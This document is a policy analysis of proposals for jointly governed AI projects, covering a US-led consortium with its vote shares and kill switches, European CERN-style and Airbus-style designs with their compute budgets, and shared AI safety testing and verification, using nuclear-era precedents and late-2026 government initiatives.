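The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. China could join later as an ordinary member, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

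| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that respect the training limits | 10% |
| Later members and private investors | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

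Requiring the founders' consent protects the allies better than the vote does. Companies could buy equity but would have no votes. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly two-thirds. It might have at least that much at the start, before anyone had bought the shares. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits the consent requirement, so under the draft the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone.

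The members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty is again looser, since it allows outside training runs above 10^27 operations if the project approves them and can check that they do not teach a model to automate AI research. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a tenth of that many operations, so the limit would not have affected them, though the project could lower it.

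Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get cheap, restricted access to the models and could trade in AI products. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

### Locks and leaks

Allies in an AI project would face the commitment problem that Fearon described, because the United States might seize the data centres as soon as the models were powerful enough. Forethought proposes three safeguards. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them.

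*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a kill switch that a single founder, such as New Zealand, could not use alone to halt the whole project. Each country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the computers would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending them to shut the project down. The switch would probably delay a seizure rather than prevent one, because whoever guards a data centre can eventually replace the hardware inside it.

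More members could also mean more leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the wartime atomic bomb project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that a large organization can keep a secret. But Belfield points out that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important of several people who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The project hid the bomb from the public better than from the Soviet Union. Several of the other spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped the leaks.

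The security risk of having more members depends on what they hold. If all nine founders know a training method, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 percent. Model weights split into nine encrypted pieces are safer, because a thief needs six of them. If a spy has an independent 20 percent chance of stealing each piece, the chance of getting at least six is only about 0.3 percent.

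These figures are illustrative, and splitting the weights protects them only in storage, since a computer has to reassemble them to run the model. Still, the figures suggest that a large membership puts methods at greater risk than weights. Forethought's 2025 history accordingly suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders.

### What allies could offer or withhold

Money is the weakest contribution the allies can offer. Under the cost shares Forethought proposes, the other eight founders would together pay $15 billion of a $100 billion programme, roughly what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in four or five months.

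Their industries matter more. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that nobody else can yet replace in the production of advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other parts of the chain. Belfield also points to British and Canadian researchers and to cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. The United States can already buy most of these things, but a partnership could guarantee supply during a shortage and keep it from China.

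Allies could also threaten to withhold these supplies, close their markets to American AI or start their own project. Forethought also lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, but acknowledges that many such threats look unlikely today. The threats would become more believable if governments thought that AGI was close and that they might lose all influence once another country had it. But the same belief would make the United States less willing to share control.

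Chip sanctions would also hurt the companies that imposed them, and Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence against China. Belfield doubts that either country would provide for its own defence, or that Britain or France would protect them instead. Allied pressure therefore seems more likely to win better terms in a project the United States already wants than to force it to join one.

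The United States has reasons of its own to accept limits. Belfield argues that China would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, because the United States could hardly persuade several allies to take part in such an attack secretly. Forethought thinks leading researchers might be more willing to work for an international project than for one that could give a single government overwhelming power. An international project could also appeal to Americans who worry about what their own government might do with that power.

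In 1964 the United States accepted less influence later in exchange for speed and control at the start. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could expect better terms if they waited. The draft AI treaty also postpones permanent terms, until 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. But by then the American lead might be permanent, and the allies would have a weaker negotiating position than before.

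Intelsat was also formed quickly for an international organization, with the first agreements coming two years after the American law. Even in that time, AI computing capacity would grow about elevenfold at its recent pace.

### Shares in place of a treaty

Bostrom suggests giving foreigners a stake without waiting for a treaty. Companies would continue to develop AGI, but people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Shares with extra votes could go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. The US government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalize them or force foreigners to sell.

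Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. Share ownership is also very unequal, but he estimates that it is slightly less unequal than giving every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing. He also expects wealthy investors in many countries to defend the companies' independence, because their money would be at risk.

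Bostrom's proposal, in which investors hold shares in an AI company, is the best of these designs at keeping know-how from spreading, because shareholders do not need to learn how the company trains its models. He doubts that a joint laboratory could prevent espionage if its staff came from many countries and some perhaps had diplomatic protection. However, the investors would not jointly govern or use a facility, so the arrangement is closer to selling a stake than to pooling resources.

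It also leaves the host government in charge of exports. After American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a Dutch member of parliament asked whether users had lost access solely because of an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. Aerdts (2026), the responsible state secretary, answered yes and added that all users had lost access. A Dutch pension fund with shares in Anthropic could not have prevented the withdrawal.

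### Scoring the designs

| Design | Separable | Far from military use | Leader wants to split the cost | Know-how contained | Political gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Belfield's partnership | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Intelsat for AGI | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Open global investment | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

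The proposals differ mainly in how well they keep know-how from spreading, because none of them can change what a frontier model can do. Bostrom's plan comes closest to meeting the rule. The American government has no costs to share with other states, although AI companies do want outside capital.

The scores on cost could change. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would lead almost any government to look for partners. If the cost kept growing at the rate Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2025 to 2028, it would reach about $37 billion in 2030, which large companies could pay without help.

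### What governments had agreed to by late 2026

No government appears to have endorsed a joint frontier AI project with the United States by early December 2026. The closest arrangement is a partnership with Japan in the Genesis Mission, the American programme of AI for science, but the two countries are not building a frontier model together. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) describes eleven joint scientific teams. *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development* reports that each government is contributing $500 million, partly to stay ahead of China.

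Washington otherwise prefers to sell AI and secure its supply chains. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reports that it promotes exports to allies of "full-stack" packages, which bundle the different layers of AI technology. In June 2026 the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to protect chip supply chains, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). These arrangements give the United States customers and secure suppliers, which a joint project might also have offered, without giving its partners a vote on American models.

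Other governments have asked mostly for oversight. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before companies release frontier models. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and check compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of at least four of the nine founders in Forethought's plan (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands), but the United States, Britain and Japan did not sign, nor did China, France or India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was planning to seek a separate global agreement through its G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

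## Proposals for a joint project among countries behind the frontier

Countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada are in much the same position as CERN's founders. None of them can easily pay for frontier AI alone, and none has a lead that its partners could take away. Under the relative-gains test, each would save a lot by splitting the cost and lose almost nothing through spillover, so even a fairly suspicious government should be willing to join.

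Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, also compare a joint AI project to CERN. After the Second World War, Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, and today European scientists work at nearly all the leading American AI companies. But CERN had the US government's support and Brookhaven's best accelerator design. American AI companies keep their methods secret, so a joint AI project would have to rediscover them or hire people who know them, perhaps against the US government's wishes.

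Governments have had a stronger motive to attempt a joint project since June 2026, when an American export control order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that the order applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

### Three designs

Three detailed proposals appeared in 2025. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a research institution. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company instead. The third, which Abecassis and colleagues published in November through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a blueprint for "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and industry but are too small to stay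 at the frontier alone.

| | CERN for AI | Oxford Martin blueprint | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated European states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Any willing bridge powers | Ten named countries, including France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and others like them |
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | No total, but about $150,000 of computing for a pilot |
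| Computers | About €25 billion of data centres | Public supercomputers and planned EU sites | Members' existing public computers |
| Control | A board of member governments | Appointed managers under government oversight | A company linking national laboratories and firms |

In the proposed CERN for AI, votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Full members could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would get only cloud services and less sensitive research. The board could suspend or expel a member that leaked technology, a power that ITER's members lack. Petropoulos and colleagues would set the institution up under EU law as a Joint Undertaking rather than through a treaty like CERN's, which would take years. EuroHPC, also a Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after the Commission proposed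 it.

Tan and colleagues think research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products people use. They propose a company that would handle pre-training, the costly stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. National firms would then adapt the model to their own languages and sell it, much as national airlines fly the same Airbus planes. The company would start with two to four laboratories, set no permanent national quotas, and plan how to close if it failed.

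The pilot would use about 100,000 chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, takes roughly 700 times as many. The pilot could therefore show that laboratories in different countries can work together, but not that they can build a frontier model.

Airbus is also an imperfect precedent, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. It sold aircraft to a few airlines, many with close ties to governments, and its designs stayed in production for decades. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and release new models every few months, so governments would find it harder to guarantee demand.

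The Oxford Martin blueprint would bring researchers together at a few core sites and let members contribute money, computers, data or staff. Members would share the trade secrets they developed together, which is easier when no member starts with a lead. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who have already moved to American companies, and citations are weak evidence of who would return.

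### What Europe has funded so far

The European Union's largest AI project is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres big enough to train frontier models. The Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026 and hopes for €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private money. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and that together they would more than double the Union's AI compute.

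Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed €1 billion and that another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Private consortia would finance and run the sites. The EU would promise to buy computing time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of each site's computers, and the participating states would have to at least match that. American cloud companies could be the main early customers, and the services they ran there might not have to meet the site's sovereignty rules.

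A government that supports a gigafactory is therefore mostly a customer, whereas CERN's members jointly govern their laboratory. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" when it likens its AI programmes to CERN. They credit CERN's success to six features:

- a treaty between governments
- independence from companies and from any single government
- a scientific and a political delegate from each member
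- stable funding over decades
- one main site
- staff who return home with what they have learned

The gigafactories lack at least a treaty, independence from companies and a single site. RAISE, the Commission's scheme for AI in science, pools even less hardware. Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's AI-for-science effort as largely a bundle of research grants. They are not neutral, since both campaign for a real CERN for AI and Hoos helped write the Oxford Martin blueprint. But the terms of the gigafactory tender support their criticism.

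On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced a project closer to their idea, the European Future AI Lab (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). European countries and companies will jointly fund the lab to work on frontier models. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Anthropic pays about as much every month, $1.25 billion, to rent one group of computers from xAI (Leicht, *The Moonshot*, 2026).

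According to *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026), the two countries have formed an AI alliance, which the Canadian minister Evan Solomon promoted at a conference in September. The Canadian AI developer Cohere and the German AI developer Aleph Alpha also have a deal, but it joins two businesses rather than creating a facility that governments pay for and run together.

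Switzerland co-founded and hosts CERN, but it is outside the European Union, which now leads most of the European projects. EU law does not bar it from taking part. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that Britain participates in EuroHPC through its association with EU research programmes. They want Switzerland as a founding member of a CERN for AI because of its universities and the AI researchers in Zurich. However, the EU sets the terms of association. Switzerland has had the same vote at CERN as France or Germany from the start, and it would need a new treaty or a specially drafted Joint Undertaking to gain a comparable position in AI.

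### Whether pooling would reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues claim that a partnership of bridge powers could build frontier models. That depends on how much it could spend.

| Project or company | Spending | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | $35–41 billion over three years | $12–14 billion |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure only | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion |
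| Leicht's proposed project | $500 billion over four years | $125 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, capital spending | Over $700 billion in 2026 | Over $700 billion |

The proposed three-year budget for a CERN for AI would cover about a year of Anthropic's compute spending. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, which a new laboratory would not have. But Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and the proposed budget dates from 2024.

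Europe could obtain enough hardware to train a single model. One gigafactory with 100,000 H100-generation chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Staying at the frontier takes much more hardware, because researchers need computers for years of experiments. Leicht estimates that a competitive project needs 5 to 6 gigawatts of power and about 3 million chips, roughly the number one major American laboratory has scheduled. All seven gigafactories together would have about 700,000 chips, or 23 percent of the 3 million.

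In Tadepalli's model of software progress, a developer with 23 percent of the leader's compute and an equal amount of research labour advances about 52 percent as fast. But governments would not control all of that compute. If they bought a third of the time on it, the developer would advance only about 32 percent as fast. Assuming equal labour is also optimistic, because AI agents now do much of the work at leading laboratories. Leicht notes that Anthropic restricts the use of its best models for developing rival ones, so a newcomer would have fewer capable agents as well as fewer chips.

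A newcomer can copy what others have discovered and so catch up faster than this model suggests. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models leave out the experiments that came before the final run. Both points can be true, because a follower can get within some months of the leader cheaply but must spend far more to catch up completely.

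The plans are also running late. The Oxford Martin blueprint relied on having a second European exascale supercomputer, Alice Recoque, in 2026 and five gigafactories by 2027. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives a new expected date of 2027 for Alice Recoque, and Brookings does not expect the first gigafactories to operate before about mid-2028.

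In September 2026 a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager called for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reported for The Next Web. The EU had about 5 percent in 2025. Even if global capacity only doubled each year, which is slower than its recent pace, Europe would need about 96 times its 2025 compute to meet that target.

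### All in, selective or specialised

Leicht argues that countries behind the frontier should compete at full scale or not at all. The proposed $500 billion project would spend $275 to $300 billion on chips and data centres and $65 billion on staff, including seven founders each guaranteed hundreds of millions of dollars in pay. Another $80 billion would go to voters, industries and host regions that might otherwise turn against the project, for example through electricity subsidies. Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if all went well, but admits that the cost estimates could be far off.

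The argument against a smaller project is that it would not help whether the United States withholds its best models or keeps selling them. If it withholds them, other countries could no longer study or copy them, and second-best models would not protect anyone. If it keeps selling them, buying would be cheaper than building. Leicht doubts that governments will ever find $500 billion for the full version and prefers that they negotiate access to American models for now.

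This argument leaves out short interruptions, like the one that actually occurred. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, and a model six months behind the frontier would have been a useful substitute. But countries can already get such a substitute without a joint project, because Chinese developers publish the weights of models near the frontier. A European model would be worth its cost mainly to users who cannot rely on Chinese ones, such as armed forces and power companies.

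Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool large training runs and computers, then concentrate on applying the models in hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organizations have invested, is already developing models for robots. Governments would support the joint effort by promising to buy its products. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, 200 times the public money planned for the gigafactories.

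Brookings estimates that selective capacity would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's project, and concedes that the most plausible European and national funds would supply only tens of billions. China is also a strong competitor in this field, having installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a cheaper partnership that would bet on research the leading companies neglect. Its members would share the cost of pre-training, pay for many small experiments and a few large ones, and look for better algorithms and more trustworthy models. Kaplan, of Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms, which supports this approach, although finding them also takes a lot of compute. Leicht objects that a rich laboratory is more likely to find any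 breakthrough first, because it can afford more experiments. Such a laboratory could also copy any discovery the partnership published and run it on far more chips.

With the money now available, countries that pooled their resources would probably produce a capable model some months behind the leaders. That may be worth having, but it is less than the Oxford Martin blueprint promises.

### Where the members would disagree

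Members would first have to decide where to put the computers. Brookings reports that EU governments already compete over who hosts, whose company leads and who pays. Seven gigafactories could satisfy several governments at once, but Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that models train somewhat better on computers in one place. Power supply is another reason to spread the computers out. Leicht would use renewable power in Scandinavia, Spain and Australia and nuclear power in France, because no single grid could supply the whole project quickly.

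National champions would be harder to accommodate. Tan and colleagues would build their company around firms such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht would buy out about half the sector for $25 billion and break up the existing companies, arguing that top researchers will not join firms that have already fallen behind. A government that has spent years supporting its own champion would probably resist Leicht's plan.

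The likely members are also divided over military use. CERN's convention bans military work, whereas Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the benefits of the partnership they propose. Switzerland, which is neutral, might object to military work, as it objected to fusion research at CERN in 1958. A ban would reassure the Swiss but give other governments less reason to fund the project. The space station's partners avoided a similar dispute by letting each partner decide which uses of its own modules counted as peaceful. An AI project could likewise let each member adapt its own copy of the model, though every additional copy would make the weights easier to steal.

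Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members of a joint project. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and the United States could offer them better access to its models. Britain made a similar choice over fusion research in 1958.

All of the projects would rely on American chips. Even Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Washington could block the sales, and to deter this, Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold the chip-making machines and materials that American companies need. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Brookings warns that such threats would invite the confrontation they were meant to prevent, and favors having members stockpile chips and buy from more suppliers.

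The United States may also press its partners not to start a separate project. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026. The draft told countries that membership of the Pax Silica chip alliance is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with the alliance's. The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organization, and Washington may never have sent the letter. But the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project among allies, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea all belong to Pax Silica.

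## Sharing only some parts of AI work: safety research, testing and verification

CERN's founders left out the reactor, and governments opened one branch of fusion research while keeping much of the other secret. Governments that will not develop frontier AI models together could likewise share only some of the related work. The main candidates are research on making AI safe, tests of what models can do, methods for verifying that states keep their agreements, and AI for open science.

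*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists four risks of cooperation on AI safety between rivals such as the United States and China: it could speed up AI progress everywhere, help a rival more than the leader, expose national secrets, or let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Helping a rival is the familiar spillover problem, while faster progress everywhere is a drawback only if stronger AI is more dangerous for both sides.

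Twenty-two researchers judged that rivals could more easily work together on verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on testing or computing infrastructure. They left assessing the benefits of cooperation in each area for later work.

| Part of AI work | What partners would share | What could leak | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about chips and training runs | Details of hardware and security systems | Rivals that want limits but distrust each other |
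| Testing | Test questions, software and results | Ways to get more out of a model, and weapons secrets | Countries without strong testing institutes |
| Safety research | Findings, computers, access to models | Techniques that also improve models, or the models themselves | Everyone at risk from unsafe AI, and developers behind the frontier |
| AI for open science | Models and computing time | Little from a narrow model, much from a general one | Scientists outside the leading companies |

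### Two nuclear tests in 1988

Rivals have developed verification methods together before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for years because they disagreed about how to verify the size of an explosion. They eventually ran a joint experiment to address the problem, described in *Joint Verification Experiment*, part of an archived history of cooperation between their weapons laboratories.

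The United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions on site. According to *Lab-to-Lab*, each team brought its own monitoring equipment, so neither had to rely on the other's instruments.

The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried near the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) said tests had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on the host's secrets. The White House was promoting the method, so its assessment was not neutral. But the two governments agreed on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

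Each superpower needed the other's cooperation, as Intelsat's members had needed one another's, because a measurement was useful only if both sides believed it. Cost was not the reason, since both could afford their own tests. Bucknall and colleagues similarly expect rivals to be more likely to trust and use an AI verification method that they developed together.

The experiment also depended on politics, since it took place during the thaw under Gorbachev, between governments that already wanted an agreement. It shows that joint research can remove a technical obstacle, but not that it can create the will to agree. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, which a government worried about leaks might see as a risk.

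### Measuring a training run

In an AI version of the experiment, each country could let the other's specialists measure a training run of known size with their own equipment and compare ways of checking how much compute it used. Bucknall and colleagues think research on such methods is unlikely to improve anyone's models, because the methods only confirm what the developer already knows.

Inspectors could still learn which chips a data centre uses, where the hardware is vulnerable and how guards protect the building. A partner might also hide a flaw in the shared method and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some proposed devices would monitor chips without detailed knowledge of them, which would protect the chipmakers' secrets.

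AI is harder to verify than nuclear tests for two reasons. First, a training run sends out no signal comparable to the shock waves that distant seismometers can detect from a large underground explosion. Second, the 1974 treaty limited the size of explosions, which the scientists could measure directly, but even a perfect measurement of compute could miss a dangerous model trained with better algorithms.

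### Tests that help the developer

Partners can share testing software at little risk. An international network of government AI safety institutes has run a trial exercise with two such tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

The techniques that testers use are more sensitive, because developers can use them too. Testers look for ways to improve a model's performance so that they can find out what it can do at its best. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their systems. A developer can also use a precise test of a dangerous skill to measure progress towards that skill.

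Writing tests of whether an AI model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may require secret knowledge. Rivals could leave those subjects out and share tests for false or biased content, where partners can contribute knowledge of more languages. This would copy CERN's solution of excluding sensitive work, but the shared tests would not cover some of the dangers that governments most want to understand.

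Testers also need access to the models. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, but the two countries are close allies. China and the United States are unlikely to get the same access to each other's unreleased models.

Rivals could instead run the same tests on their own models and exchange only the scores, but each would have to trust the other's scores. Researchers are working on audits whose results outsiders can verify. The methods are immature, so a useful exchange between rivals may have to wait until they improve.

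### A laboratory for safety

An essay by Chatham House, a London think tank, considers an international body that would study AI safety without building frontier models. Governments would give it data centres and staff. It would produce tests of how reliably models behave, tools for auditing them and data for detecting harmful biases. Private companies may have too little reason to provide these. Poorer countries would gain most from the body's computers, since their researchers often have few of their own.

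The laboratory would need privileged access to the leading companies' models and training data. Chatham House points out that some testing work might require copying a model, which could help it spread before anyone had tested it properly. Research on how models work internally could often use older models. That would make the laboratory easier to share, but it would not be studying current systems. Safety researchers might also learn more by working inside the companies, close to the newest models.

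Even a laboratory with no access to guarded models could spread useful capabilities, because many safety techniques also make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful advice and also more helpful to customers. Methods that make AI agents more reliable would also help an army that wanted to use those agents.

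A leader may still want its rival to have some safety techniques. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization, with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

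The earlier test for sharing, d + p > k·s, can include both effects. Suppose a technique reduces a common danger by an amount worth 3 to each state, and the leader has k = 2. If the technique has no other benefit (p = 0), the leader should share it when the extra capability it gives the rival is worth less than 1.5. A device that shuts down a malfunctioning model might pass this test, while a training method that makes every model much more capable probably would not.

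A single technique can improve both safety and capability, so an AI safety laboratory would need to judge each project separately. Its members would probably disagree about some projects, especially because nobody knows all the uses of a discovery in advance.

### Public AI for scientists

In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), a mathematician proposes publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Researchers would get free basic access and could apply for more computing power, much as astronomers apply for telescope time. The proposal came after OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

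Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons for a public system. Scientists need to protect confidential data, and they need to be sure that a company's models will not reuse their unpublished ideas. Companies also have an incentive to favor speed and spectacular results over careful explanation. Finally, only a few researchers can use the strongest unreleased models. Julia Stadlmann spent two years improving a record about gaps between prime numbers, the first improvement in more than a decade, and AI-assisted efforts surpassed her result within days.

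A public service could meet the first two needs by running a freely available model on computers it controlled. Giving scientists the best models would require a frontier developer, which would bring problems of cost and secrecy. Koukoulopoulos suggests that the European Union and Canada cooperate, and notes that Canada has committed C$2 billion to AI computing over five years. Anthropic spends roughly that much on compute and infrastructure in two weeks.

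A general model could still do harm if only scientists used it, because one that is good at mathematics may also be good at breaking codes. Narrower models are easier to share. On 15 October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent to build a model for particle physics. They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions so that it can identify particles, flag unexpected signals and evaluate detector designs.

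Such a model would have little direct military value, and CERN wants the resulting capabilities to serve the whole physics community. But the model would not help a mathematician prove a theorem. Whether a scientific model is safe to share also depends on its subject as well as its breadth, since a narrow model trained to design viruses could be more dangerous than a general assistant.

### A laboratory or an inspectorate

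Some campaigners for limits on AI consider any CERN for AI a distraction. They argue that political will and enforcement are scarcer than research. A safety laboratory without legal powers could not make companies follow its advice, and a laboratory that built models would probably be another competitor trailing the leaders. They want governments to agree first on which AI developments to prohibit, then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

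The nuclear record only partly supports that order. The agency began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the treaty later gave it much broader inspection duties. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set its limit first, but went unratified for 16 years, largely because the two sides had not agreed on verification. Joint research on methods can therefore be part of building an inspectorate. The superpowers settled much of their technical dispute with two test explosions, so such research does not have to involve a permanent laboratory.

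An inspectorate avoids some of the obstacles to joint development. The leader would not have to teach anyone how to train a model, and it could join even if it needed no help with the cost. But inspectors would have to enter data centres that serve armies, companies and hospitals. That puts AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where the necessary inspections are too risky to allow. States can therefore share the development of verification methods more easily than the access needed to apply them.

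A small shared computing cluster for safety research could also be used to test verification devices, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Inspectors could practise there before asking to enter national data centres. Because the members would own the cluster jointly, it would contain fewer secrets than those centres do. The operator would still have to screen users, as EuroHPC does, to stop members from training dangerous models on it.

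### What governments proposed in November 2026

None of the three main initiatives of November 2026 would create a joint frontier laboratory. They are mostly about sharing information and testing methods.

| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact | UN framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Signed declaration | British plan for 2027 | Call for an agreement within a year |
| Testing | Common methods and a public collection of non-sensitive findings | Independent checks and British expertise | Common approaches and independent evaluation |
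| Incidents | Information on serious cyber and control incidents | Prompt reports from developers | More openness about incidents and near misses |
| Joint ownership of models or weights | No | No | No |

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The shared material could include test tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

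The Paris Call is weaker on access to models. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognize the value of sharing information about incidents quickly but agree only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for it. They also promise ways to shut down models under their control, including during training, though each developer would operate its own shutdown mechanism.

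The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. The list of signatories grew after the meeting. The first version named six national leaders and ten companies (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). By 23 November, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 leaders of AI organizations (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

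That day, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get help carrying out these measures. Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

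The summit's participants went further on hardware and proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies create shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). This is the closest of the November proposals to pooling, but it is meant to give poorer countries basic computing power, which is far less than a frontier developer needs.

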